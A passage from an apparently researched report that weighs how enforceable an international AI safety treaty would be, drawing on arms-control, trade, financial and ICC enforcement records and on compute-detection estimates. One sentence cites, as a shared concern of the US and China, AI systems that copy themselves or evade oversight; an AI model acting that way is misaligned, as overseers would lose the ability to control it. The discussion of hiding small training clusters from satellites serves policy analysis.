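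| Promises not to interfere with the other side's satellites and sensors | 10 | 0 |
| Bans on concealment | 7 | 0 |

Two governments can inspect each other, but mutual inspection among a hundred would be chaotic, and an accusation from a neutral body is harder to dismiss as politics. Institutions also use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight or nine times as often as governments that inspect each other directly. These figures show what negotiators chose, not which choice worked better. The treaty between Washington and Moscow explicitly allowed each side to spy on the other by satellite, but no multilateral treaty in the database has such a provision.

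**Chemical weapons.** The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and now has 193 members. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons watched them destroy every stockpile they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023, five and eleven years after their final deadline, and neither faced a penalty. Both were late because destroying nerve gas safely is difficult, and the delays were not generally seen as attempts to hide anything. This is the sort of breach Chayes and Chayes have in mind.

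The Chemical Weapons Convention has worked less well against deliberate violations. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of another at short notice, and the accused cannot refuse, but no member has ever demanded one. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that members don't request these inspections when a great power backs the violator. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack on a Damascus suburb and an American threat of force, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Its forces later used sarin again. After a joint UN investigation blamed the government in 2017, Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate. In 2021 the members took away Syria's vote in the treaty's organisation, but this did not punish the officers who had ordered the attacks.

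Russia fared better than its client, Syria. In 2018 a nerve agent of a type developed in the Soviet Union poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury. More than two dozen countries expelled Russian diplomats, and in 2023 Russia lost its seat on the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Britain never asked for a challenge inspection, presumably because it expected Russia to clean the site before inspectors arrived.

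Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that unusual activity in a data centre should automatically trigger a visit from an AI inspectorate, without one government having to accuse another. This would remove the political choice from opening a case, but somebody would still have to set the threshold, and the host government would still control access to the site.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. The five countries that had already tested a weapon kept their arsenals and had no duty to accept the same inspections. President Kennedy had feared that 15 or more countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, and today nine have it.

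How much of that is due to inspection is uncertain. In the 1970s American pressure, not an IAEA report, ended plans in South Korea and Taiwan to build plants that could extract plutonium. Both depended on the United States for their defence. The inspectors missed Iraq's weapons programme until after the 1991 Gulf War, partly because they visited only the sites Iraq had declared. Some of the programme's equipment came from companies in the United States and West Germany, whose governments had promised to control such exports. After the inspectors' failure in Iraq, the agency drew up a stronger agreement in 1997 that gives them wider access, but countries can decline to sign it.

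Accurate detection did not stop North Korea from developing nuclear weapons. In 1992, IAEA analysis suggested that the country had made more plutonium than it admitted. It left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Finke notes that the UN does not recognise the withdrawal, but this has made no practical difference.

An opposition group, not inspectors, exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the IAEA confirmed the breach, the Security Council imposed sanctions, and Iran agreed in 2015 to strict limits and close monitoring in return for sanctions relief. The IAEA was still reporting that Iran was complying when the United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions. Iran then began to exceed the limits, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear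 sites. Inspections had worked, but the deal failed because one of its strongest members left.

The NPT may also have depended on the balance of power at the time. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. One of them argues that the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control in the 1940s because it would have locked in the American lead, and that a treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other. The United States currently leads China in AI by some months, so the failed 1940s plan might be a better guide to AI treaties than the NPT.

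### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. Members exchange information voluntarily and may complain to the Security Council. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositary governments, secretly expanded its weapons programme at about the time it joined. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

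The Soviet biological weapons programme did not stay completely secret. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The next year the United States accused Moscow of breaching the Biological Weapons Convention, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Americans had no right to visit the site, so they could not prove their case, and the Soviet Union would have vetoed a complaint to the Security Council. The scale of the programme became clear only when senior scientists defected, the first in 1989.

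Inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention might well have missed laboratories that could pass for vaccine plants, and in the 1990s Russia kept British and American visitors out of its military sites. But when Moscow blamed the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak on tainted meat, a right to request entry would have obliged it to respond to other governments' requests. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on verifying the convention, partly because it feared for the commercial secrets of its drug companies. American AI companies could make the same argument about their models at least as persuasively.

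### Reciprocity between rivals

Treaties between Washington and Moscow had no court, no fines and no neutral inspectors. Each government enforced them by being ready to stop complying.

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles in under four years. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, and watched every truck that left, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. START I cut strategic weapons by about a third. Downs and colleagues accept that these were deep agreements with no formal enforcement, which is a problem for their theory, but reply that the Soviet system was collapsing and might have made the cuts anyway. They may be right, but a government that expected to disarm regardless would have had less reason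 to let foreign inspectors into its factories.

The clearest success was the Soviet Union's agreement to dismantle a radar that violated the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The treaty allowed each side to put early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory. According to Chayes and Chayes, the Soviet Union first built some up to 400 kilometres inside its border, which was arguably legal, and the United States did not object. The Soviet Union then built one at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres inside, which American satellites found in 1983. The United States later refused to conclude a new strategic arms treaty until the radar was gone, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle it. No international court has made a great power reverse a violation of a security treaty.

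Later breaches led to the end of the INF Treaty. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile the treaty banned. Russia denied it, talks failed, and the United States withdrew in 2019. The withdrawal freed both countries to build the missiles, which suited Russia because it already had them.

New START followed a similar course more slowly. From 2011 it limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed 18 inspections a year. The pandemic stopped the inspections in 2020, and in August 2022 Russia refused to resume them. It suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. In response, the United States withheld data and, that June, revoked the visas of Russian inspectors, as Wasil and colleagues record. Both governments said they would stay within the limits, but neither could now check whether the other did. The treaty expired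 on 5 February 2026 with no successor.

Reciprocity failed here because the threat to stop complying works only on a government that still wants the treaty. Russia had decided that pressure over Ukraine was worth more than inspections, so it lost little from the American response. Both governments still promised to respect the treaty's limits after the suspension, perhaps because each feared a larger arsenal on the other side.

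*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) applies the same logic to AI. A side that detects defection can abandon the agreement at once, so a defector gains only what it can do before the other side leaves. If detection were almost immediate, the defector would have only hours to gain a decisive advantage, compared with five years if the other side took as long to withdraw as the United States did after accusing Russia of violating the INF Treaty.

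### Authorised retaliation

The World Trade Organization (WTO) gives reciprocity a legal form. A government that thinks another has broken the rules can bring a case to a panel. If it wins and the other side does not comply, it may raise tariffs on that country's goods up to a limit that arbitrators set. Under the WTO's predecessor, GATT, the loser could block the ruling. Since 1995, rulings and retaliation have gone ahead unless every member, including the winner, agrees to stop them. Downs and colleagues see this as evidence for their theory, because governments accepted stronger enforcement in the same negotiations that produced deeper cuts in trade barriers.

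The threat of retaliatory tariffs has worked against the United States. In 2002 President Bush put tariffs of up to 30 per cent on steel. The WTO ruled against them in November 2003, and the European Union prepared tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods, many of them from states that mattered in the next election. Bush lifted the steel tariffs within a month of the ruling.

The size of the complainant matters a lot. Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country of about 100,000 people, won a case against American restrictions on online gambling, and in 2007 arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by up to $21 million a year. Tariffs on that scale would have hurt Antiguan shoppers more than American exporters, and the United States kept its restrictions. Brazil did better in a case over cotton subsidies. It won the right to retaliate by several hundred million dollars a year. The United States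 kept most of the subsidies but paid Brazil's cotton industry so that Brazil would not retaliate.

Arbitrators set the penalty according to the harm to the complainant. The reasoning of Downs and colleagues implies that this is the wrong measure, since a penalty deters only if it exceeds the violator's gain. They suspect governments want penalties to be affordable, because every leader expects to need protection for some industry eventually.

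The United States also disabled the system without leaving it. From 2017 it blocked the appointment of judges to the WTO's appeals body, which lost its quorum in December 2019. A government that loses a case can now stall it by appealing, because there are no judges to hear the appeal. Some members have agreed to use arbitrators in disputes with each other, but the United States has not joined.

### Pressure from banks

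The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, works without a treaty. It publishes standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism, sends evaluators to see whether countries meet them, and lists those that don't. Its "grey list" is for countries under closer monitoring, and its "black list" is for those with the most serious failings, which has recently included only North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

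Banks that handle payments from a grey-listed country face more paperwork and a higher risk of being fined by their own regulators, so they charge more or drop the customer. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of its GDP. The estimate is uncertain because listed countries often have other problems that could also reduce these flows, but governments act as if the loss were real. Pakistan spent four years on the grey list and passed a series of new laws before the Financial Action Task Force removed it in 2022.

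Listing has an advantage over the other mechanisms because no government has to decide to punish anyone. Banks act to protect themselves, and their combined actions amount to a sanction. The same caution among banks now threatens the ICC's accounts, which suggests that the method depends heavily on who controls access to the dollar.

This method has limits against powerful countries. In 2016 the task force's evaluators gave the United States the lowest possible rating on identifying the real owners of companies, but the task force never listed it. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the task force suspended Russia's membership, but its members did not agree to Ukraine's repeated requests to blacklist Russia. It is hard to imagine the task force listing the United States or China, and banks might ignore such a listing.

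### When great powers backed down

In ten well-known cases under the regimes above, the United States, China, or the Soviet Union (later Russia) faced a serious accusation of breaking a rule it had accepted.

| Breach | What others did | Did the government back down? |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | Accusation in 1980 | No |
| Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk | Held up a new arms treaty | Yes, 1989 |
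| Russian CFC production | Paid for factories to close | Yes, 2000 |
| American steel tariffs | Prepared tariffs on $2.2 billion of goods | Yes, 2003 |
| American restrictions on Antiguan gambling sites | Won the right to retaliate by $21 million a year | No |
| American cotton subsidies | Threatened larger retaliation | No, but it paid Brazil |
| Russian missile banned by INF | Left the treaty | No |
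| Russian nerve agent in Salisbury | Expelled diplomats | No |
| CFC-11 from eastern China | Published the evidence | Yes, by 2019 |
| Russian refusal of New START inspections | Withheld data and visas | No |

Four of the ten backed down. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 17 to 69 per cent. The list also leaves out breaches that nobody discovered, which would lower the rate, and disputes that diplomats settled before they became famous, which would raise it. Still, four in ten is a much better record than the ICC's with serving leaders.

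Governments retreated in three of the five cases about trade or pollution, but in one of the five about weapons. In those three they gave up little: a tariff that was already hurting American carmakers, some old factories that foreigners paid to close, and illegal workshops that Beijing had not wanted. Krasnoyarsk is the exception worth studying, because the radar was a strategic asset and Moscow paid to remove it. That took six years, a new Soviet leader, and an American president offering a treaty that the leader wanted more than the radar.

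## Where does the comparison with AI hold, and where does it fail?

An AI agreement could turn out like the dispute over Krasnoyarsk, where a powerful rival withheld something the violator wanted, or like Bashir's travels, where nobody penalized his hosts for receiving him. The outcome depends largely on how far the conditions that weakened the International Criminal Court would recur.

### What the two cases share

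The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for AI, are among the strongest states that stayed out of the Court. A co-chair of a United Nations meeting reported that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. The Court can do useful work in Congo or Libya without American or Chinese membership, but an AI limit that bound neither country would not cover nearly nine-tenths of those models. Their absence would therefore damage an AI treaty more than it damages the Court.

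AI inspectors would also depend on the governments they were policing, and in one way they would be worse off than the Court's prosecutors. Any member can arrest a wanted leader who lands on its territory, but only the accused government can let inspectors into its data centres. The closest parallel in the Court's record is a request that a government surrender its own serving leader, which no government has ever done.

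Refusing inspections under an AI treaty would have worse consequences for a government, though, than refusing to arrest a suspect for the International Criminal Court. Hungary's decision to let Netanyahu go home gave no evidence of whether he was guilty. If a government kept inspectors out of a data centre, its rival would suspect a serious violation and could act on the refusal alone.

An AI inspectorate would need staff from the industry as well as a government's permission to inspect. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that international weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The inspectorate would probably hire people who had recently worked for the companies they inspected, or who hoped to.

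A Security Council referral would not help against either leading AI country, because it would be vetoed, as France's proposed referral of Syria was.

### A breach that threatens the other party

Most governments lose little by ignoring atrocities abroad, but a secret AI project would threaten the other party to the treaty directly. If Beijing discovered that an American laboratory was training a forbidden model, it could respond by restarting its own training, without needing sympathy for distant victims or anybody's police.

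An AI treaty with few parties is also easier to enforce. Each of the Court's 125 members can leave a difficult arrest to someone else, but in an agreement between two leading powers, each would know that if it did not respond to a breach, probably nobody would.

*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) bases a proposal on this mutual interest. Wagman, a former chair of the Financial Action Task Force's risk group, thinks the two governments need only agree that neither gains from losing control of systems that can copy themselves, evade oversight or help someone cause a biological disaster. They do not need to agree about privacy, censorship or military uses of AI.

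But the threat behind reciprocity is harder to believe for an AI treaty than in trade. Many politicians would like to raise tariffs anyway, whereas resuming an AI race would bring back the danger that led governments to sign. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a wronged government as carrying out the threat to resume if its gain from recovering its strategic position exceeds the extra cost of development plus the extra risk of catastrophe. With the model's invented values, the gain is 1.2 and the loss is 0.8, so the threat is believable.

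The added risk to everything the government values apart from strategic control, such as its people's lives, accounts for 0.2 of that loss. If the government valued those things more than three times as highly, and all else stayed the same, the loss would exceed 1.2 and it would do better to keep waiting. So the governments most afraid of AI, which have the best reason to want a treaty, could be the least able to enforce it by threatening to race. They would need a penalty that did not endanger them, such as cutting off the violator's supply of chips. Still, enforcement should be easier than the Court's record suggests, since the Court's members have no comparable way to answer a breach.

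### Counting chips and finding the hidden ones

Too many countries make rifles for anyone to stop an army from committing atrocities by cutting off its supply, but advanced chips come from very few places. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that goes with them, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A coalition could therefore cut off a violator's supply of new chips without entering its territory. But Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands all rely on American protection, so this would work much better against China than against the United States.

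Chips that companies already own are a harder problem. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to their owners. They think investigators could probably trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, enough for about a hundred clusters of 10,000 chips.

Whether anyone could find such a cluster depends on its size. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which satellites can see. One automated search of satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's, and a 100-chip facility fits in a 12-metre container. These figures are for sites whose owners are not trying to hide them. If an owner is, Koopmanschap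 and Barten do not rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

The reviewed drafts that set a firm cap on training put it between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. The table shows how long a hidden cluster would take to reach three possible caps if each H100 performed 10¹⁵ operations a second without interruption. Real training runs are less efficient and might take two or three times as long.

| Hidden chips | Cap of 10²⁴ FLOP | Cap of 10²⁵ FLOP | Cap of 10²⁷ FLOP |
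|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 months | 3 years | 300 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 4 months |

A cluster too small for satellites to recognise could exceed the strictest cap in a couple of weeks, but would need decades to exceed the loosest. Governments could therefore enforce a loose cap with much of their existing monitoring, while a strict cap would require them to find clusters the size of a shipping container. The strict cap is also safer, and any cap will have to keep falling as algorithms improve. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that developers are getting better at spreading training over many small clusters.

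AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that with inspectors working beside the staff, hiding an unapproved training run would be like getting a plane off a runway without air-traffic control noticing. That seems right for declared sites, but this kind of inspection does not help find undeclared ones.

The Court has seldom had trouble learning that a crime took place, because atrocities leave graves and survivors. Its investigations usually stall because governments withhold suspects or evidence. A secret training run might leave no witnesses except the engineers who carried it out. The resulting model is also a file. Hatz reports that uranium has no real counterpart to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, which anyone can copy once they are released. Serbia could still arrest Karadžić after 13 years, but no government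 can recall a model that has spread.

### Why the Court cannot try a company

As Pearce concedes, the Court prosecutes individuals, not the companies that an AI treaty would mostly concern. Article 25, reproduced in Public.Law's *Rome Statute*, limits the Court's jurisdiction to "natural persons", meaning human beings.

In 1998, negotiators considered letting the International Criminal Court try companies and decided against it. Scheffer (2016), who led the American delegation, explains in *Corporate Liability under the Rome Statute* that they had too little time to work the idea out. Few countries could then convict a company of a crime, which would have made complementarity unworkable, because the Court can leave a case to national judges only if those judges can try the accused. Including companies might also have discouraged many governments from joining.

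Many more countries now prosecute companies, but an amendment allowing the International Criminal Court to do so would need approval from two-thirds of its members and then ratification by seven-eighths. Scheffer expects countries whose economies depend on multinationals to resist. Judges would also have to decide who represents a company at trial and which penalties they could impose on it.

The Court can prosecute executives, at least on paper. It tried Joshua Arap Sang, head of operations at a Kenyan radio station, alongside Ruto for allegedly directing violence through coded messages on air, but both cases collapsed in 2016. An executive must also have taken part in one of the Court's four crimes, in a situation it is already investigating, and training too large a model is not one of those crimes. An American executive might also claim protection under the non-surrender agreements that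 the United States signed after 2002, though Scheffer, who helped draft the article behind those agreements, says its negotiators never meant to shield private businesspeople.

An AI treaty could create its own offence for individuals, who, unlike companies, can be imprisoned as well as fined. But imprisoning someone requires catching them first, whereas a company can be punished without an arrest wherever it has assets or wants to sell its products.

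The case of Lafarge, a French cement maker, shows that a national court can punish a company as well as its managers. In April 2026 a Paris court found that Lafarge had paid about €5.6 million to Islamic State and other armed groups to keep its factory in Syria running. The judges sentenced the former chief executive, Bruno Lafont, to six years in prison and fined the company €1.125 million (Schumacher, *France*, 2026). Lafarge, Lafont and seven other defendants have appealed (Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, *Lafarge and former CEO appeal conviction for financing armed groups in Syria*, 2026). French judges have also been investigating the company for complicity in crimes against humanity, a crime for which the ICC could try only its managers.

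The French fine was the legal maximum for the offence, but it was a fifth of what the court found Lafarge had paid the groups. In 2022 Lafarge pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay $778 million, Dawn reported, about 120 times what it had paid the groups. An American court punished a French company for what it did in Syria. A government with a large market could do the same to a foreign AI developer. This is also the simplest answer to Pearce's worry that a company might break the rules in one country and profit in another.

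The size of the penalty matters. The European Union's AI Act, which Pearce regards as the closest existing model for an AI treaty, sets fines for prohibited practices at up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A developer might willingly pay that if it expected a forbidden AI model to transform its business. Losing access to chips or cloud computing would hurt more and take effect immediately.

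Treaties already require governments to hold companies liable. TRIAL International's *The Liability of Legal Persons in the Future Convention* (2026) points to the UN conventions on corruption, organised crime and the financing of terrorism. It contrasts them with the draft treaty on crimes against humanity, which asks each state to make companies liable "subject to the provisions of its national law" and "where appropriate". A government could comply without making companies liable, by deciding that it was not appropriate. Negotiators may still remove the two phrases, since the International Commission of Jurists expects the treaty conference to meet in 2028 and 2029. Anyone drafting an AI agreement would do well to avoid both.

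On balance, a duty that falls on companies makes enforcement easier than the Court's record suggests, provided the company's own government does not defend it, which is a lot to assume. The United States has sanctioned the Court even though no American has faced a warrant, and it would hardly let foreign regulators cripple one of its leading AI companies. Penalties on companies would also not apply to government laboratories.

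### How quickly cheating pays

An international criminal court can hold a trial 20 years after a massacre and still punish the guilty and establish what happened. An AI agreement, however, has to prevent the forbidden system from being built, because a government that already has it may no longer fear punishment. According to a Lawfare essay that calls the AI race a mistake, the participants believe that the winner will "rule the world". No leader the Court has charged stood to gain that much from his crimes.

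*Agreements Have a Clock* explains why the danger might grow during a pause. Suppose two countries stop developing more capable AI and one is six months behind. Both keep acquiring chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. If the country that is behind cheats on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the level at which its rival stopped. If it complies for a year before cheating, the gap in capability is the same, but it has four times as much computing power and needs only 8.6 months. After two years, it needs 5.7 months.

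A fixed standard of inspection can therefore become useless as a pause goes on. Inspectors who always find a violation within ten months would be quick enough at the start of the pause but too late a year into it. With the model's baseline numbers, both governments have reason to comply until about month 19. If monitoring cost half as much, they would have reason to comply until about month 32, and if it cost twice as much, no agreement would be workable even on the first day. The time is shorter still when the countries are nearly equal, since a country six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up.

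These dates are illustrative, because the model is based on a scenario, not measurements of either country. The model also assumes that overtaking the rival temporarily is decisive. In its own calibration, a country that secretly moved ahead would still lose the race, because the rival would resume development and finish first. If a temporary lead brings no lasting advantage, cheating is much less tempting. Nobody knows whether a temporary lead would be decisive, and the answer probably affects the forecast more than anything else in the comparison.

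The practical answer is to act earlier. Wagman suggests that governments agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI systems doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, and slow specified kinds of work when those signs appear. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers rules built into the chips. These might be the better choice if even a short breach could be decisive, because they would block the breach instead of reporting it. The Court's experience offers little help with either idea because its procedures begin after a crime.

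### Machines with two uses

Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, while the same group of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. An inspector who finds sarin has therefore found a violation, whereas one who finds a busy data centre must still judge whether the model inside is dangerous. Killing prisoners resembles the sarin case, because it is a crime whatever the reason. The Court does face judgements like the data centre inspector's when an army bombs a target that may or may not have been military, and those cases have been among the hardest to bring.

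Governments would also hesitate to close a shared data centre because doing so could interrupt hospitals and banks, whereas closing a chemical weapons plant hurts nobody else. AI rules would also become outdated quickly. The chemical weapons inspection procedures of 1997 still largely work, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months.

Civilian use removes much of the commercial reason to cheat. Companies make money from models by selling them, but customers would soon notice a product much better than the rules allowed, so a company could not openly sell a model that broke them. Military reasons to cheat would remain, as would the advantage of using a secret model to do AI research.

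### Do analogies mislead?

Researchers often compare AI with nuclear technology, and critics often object. According to the objections Hatz collects, AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, private companies lead its development, it is digital and hard to detect, and it changes quickly. Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas the destruction of Hiroshima left little doubt about how dangerous the bomb was.

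Hatz replies that a poor analogy can still be useful. Nuclear history provides terms for thinking about deterrence and stability. It also offers warnings, such as the failure of the American plan for international control in the 1940s, and shows that governments have seriously considered radical ideas. These uses don't require AI to resemble uranium, and sometimes the differences between the two are instructive.

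This defence justifies Pearce's use of the Court, since he wants designers to study its rules and political troubles, but it does not justify a forecast. How often governments complied with one treaty predicts how often they will comply with another only if the two treaties are alike in whatever caused the compliance. By that standard, most of the objections apply more strongly to comparisons with the Court than to comparisons with nuclear weapons, because arms control at least concerns dangerous equipment held by rivals.

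Nearly every government says that genocide is wrong, yet many declined to arrest a president whom the International Criminal Court had charged with it. Agreement that something is terrible evidently does not make governments act on it, so a consensus about the dangers of AI might achieve less than its advocates hope.

The comparison holds only for how a government behaves when an outside body asks it to do something that would hurt its own officials or a powerful friend. That behavior has little to do with technology. The Court's record is arguably better evidence of it than nuclear history, which offers few independent cases, although hardly any of the Court's cases involve a great power that had accepted the rule. The record is much weaker evidence on whether inspectors would notice a breach, how tempting a breach would be, or how a frightened rival would respond.

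People can also choose an analogy to support a conclusion they have already reached. Supporters of an AI treaty can cite the ozone agreement, and opponents can cite Bashir. Evidence from AI itself would be harder to select this way, and it may soon start to accumulate. One small but direct test would be whether the United States or China uses their planned channel for AI incidents to admit something embarrassing.

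## How enforceable would an AI safety agreement be?

Forecasters have estimated the odds that governments will sign an AI treaty, but not what would happen to a government that broke one. The estimate below is this reference's own, made by assigning each of the five steps of enforcement a range based on the record and multiplying them. The inputs are crude, so each appears with the count behind it, and readers who disagree can use different ones.

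The calculation assumes that an agreement exists and that a party has seriously breached it, for example with a secret training run far above the agreed compute cap. It estimates the chance that both the violator suffers the penalty and the agreement, or the body that runs it, still works afterwards.

### A court with no police

The first design copies the International Criminal Court. Any state may join, judges can charge officials and executives, and governments have to make the arrests. Where the enforcement record includes a count, the range covers the true rates that could plausibly have produced it in such a small sample. Most of the figures are rounded to the nearest 5 per cent.

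The International Criminal Court has 125 members out of 193 UN member states, or 65 per cent, and nearly every country has accepted the ban on chemical weapons. This suggests a 65 to 100 per cent chance that a small state would be bound by an AI safety treaty. For a great power, the range is 5 to 40 per cent. The high figure is 40 per cent because two of the Security Council's five permanent members, Britain and France, joined the Court. The low figure comes from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' probabilities. In October 2025, forecasters there gave a 5 per cent chance that the United States would sign a ban on lethal autonomous weapons before 2031 (*Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition of Lethal*, 2021).

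The International Criminal Court's experience is little help in judging whether breaches of an AI safety treaty would be detected, because people report massacres, while a hidden training run would have few witnesses outside the project. In the year to September 2025, the Court's prosecutors received 83,119 submissions through their website, and 3,373 of them held directly relevant information about crimes the Court can try, according to the ICC. Treaties on weapons and pollution are a closer match, and the earlier sections described ten secret breaches of them. Others found out about five while they could still act: the Krasnoyarsk radar, Russia's banned missile, North Korea's plutonium, Iran's nuclear programme and the CFC-11 from eastern China. They found out about the other five late or not at all: Japan's overweight cruisers, Soviet biological weapons, Iraq's nuclear programme, the sarin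 Syria kept and the nerve agent used in Salisbury.

Five of the ten breaches were caught in time, which gives a range of 25 to 75 per cent for the rate of timely detection. The true rate is probably lower, because the count leaves out breaches that nobody found. Five of the ten took place in China, Russia or the Soviet Union, and others caught three of those in time, so there is no good reason to use a different range for great powers.

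The International Criminal Court opened investigations in six of the seven situations involving protected governments that it could reach without the Security Council. A small state without a protector should be no better at avoiding investigation, which suggests a 50 to 95 per cent chance that a case would be opened against it. An investigation that never names anyone, like the one into Americans in Afghanistan, punishes nobody, so public warrants for the suspected government's officials are a better basis for estimating a great power's chance. Judges issued them in two of the seven situations, which gives 10 to 65 per cent.

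One in 15 of the serving leaders and officials wanted by the International Criminal Court has reached The Hague, compared with about half of the rebels, militia members and former officials. Based on those rates, the estimated chance that enforcement of an AI safety agreement would be carried out against a small state is 7 to 50 per cent. For a great power, the estimate is 1 to 7 per cent, with 7 per cent as the upper end because none of the six Russians wanted by the Court has been arrested.

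Arrests are the hardest thing the Court asks of governments, but they make up a small share of its requests. In the same year, its registry sent 206 requests for judicial cooperation and its prosecutors sent 478 requests for assistance. Governments presumably answer many of the routine ones, so the arrest rate may understate how well they would comply with an AI treaty body that mainly requests records.

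No small state has closed an international court, although Rwanda once stopped a tribunal's trials by keeping witnesses at home. The estimate that an institution has a 90 to 100 per cent chance of surviving a small state's opposition is a judgement. Great powers have done more damage. American sanctions in 2020 did not stop the International Criminal Court, but the United States emptied the WTO's appeals body, and a Russian veto ended the joint investigation of chemical attacks in Syria. One of these three institutions survived, which gives a range of 5 to 80 per cent for the chance of surviving a great power's opposition.

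That count excludes the current campaign against the Court because nobody knows how it will end. Akane (2026), who had to send her speech as a recording, promised in *Presentation of the Court's Annual Report to the United Nations* that the Court would "continue to fully discharge its mandate". Some people at the Assembly's November meeting argued for offering Washington concessions, according to Naharnet's *Under sanctions from Washington, International Criminal Court holds its annual meeting* (2026). If the Court kept its building and staff but dropped its cases against the strongest states, it would fail the fifth step too.

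| Step | Small state | Great power | Count behind the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound | 65–100% | 5–40% | Membership of the Court; forecast for a weapons ban |
| Detected | 25–75% | 25–75% | 5 of 10 secret treaty breaches |
| Case opened | 50–95% | 10–65% | 6 of 7 investigations; 2 of 7 with warrants |
| Carried out | 7–50% | 1–7% | Arrest rates by position |
| Survives | 90–100% | 5–80% | Judgement; 1 of 3 institutions |

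For a small state, multiplying the midpoints of the five ranges gives 8 per cent, the low ends 0.5 per cent and the high ends 36 per cent. For a great power, the midpoints give less than 0.1 per cent and the high ends 1 per cent. The low and high results are outer limits, because the five inputs are unlikely to all be at the same end of their ranges.

### Why the steps are not independent

Multiplying the rates for each step would give the exact chance that a breach is punished if each rate were measured among breaches that had already passed the earlier steps. But the detection rate here comes from arms control and the arrest rate from atrocity trials, so multiplying them assumes that a breach that reaches the warrant stage is no easier or harder to punish than the average breach.

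Multiplying the average rates for each step is probably wrong, because having a powerful patron affects a state's chances at nearly every step. Suppose half of all small states have a patron, and a body opens a case against 90 per cent of the states without one and carries out its measure in 60 per cent of those cases. For states with patrons, the figures are 30 and 10 per cent. The average rates are 60 and 35 per cent, which multiply to 21 per cent. But the body punishes 54 per cent of the states without patrons and 3 per cent of those with them, an average of about 28 per cent. Multiplying averages understates enforcement across all small states and greatly overstates it for those with patrons. The 8 per cent calculated above is therefore too low for an isolated state and too high for a close ally of Moscow, Beijing or Washington.

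Two errors make the estimate for great powers too low. Prosecutors who fear retaliation open fewer cases, so the rate for opening cases already reflects some of the damage that the fifth step counts again. The great-power arrest figures also come from a government that never joined the Court, and one that had joined might cooperate more. On the other hand, a government determined enough to cheat on something so important would also hide the breach better, obstruct the case and retaliate harder, which makes the estimate too high. These effects are hard to weigh, but even if the estimate for a great power were ten times higher, it would still be under 1 per cent.

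### Three other designs

**An inspectorate could report to the Security Council.** Governments or UN investigators have asked the Council to refer six situations to the International Criminal Court, and it referred two, Darfur and Libya. That record suggests a 10 to 70 per cent chance that the Council would open a case against a small state. Its usual penalty is a sanction, and governments find it easier to withhold goods than to hand over a person. American pressure ended the plans for plutonium plants in South Korea and Taiwan, and the ozone treaty's trade ban gave South Korea a reason to join, but some goods got past the controls on Iraq. Three successes out of four suggest a 30 to 95 per cent chance that a penalty would be carried out. The estimates for the other steps are the same as for the court.

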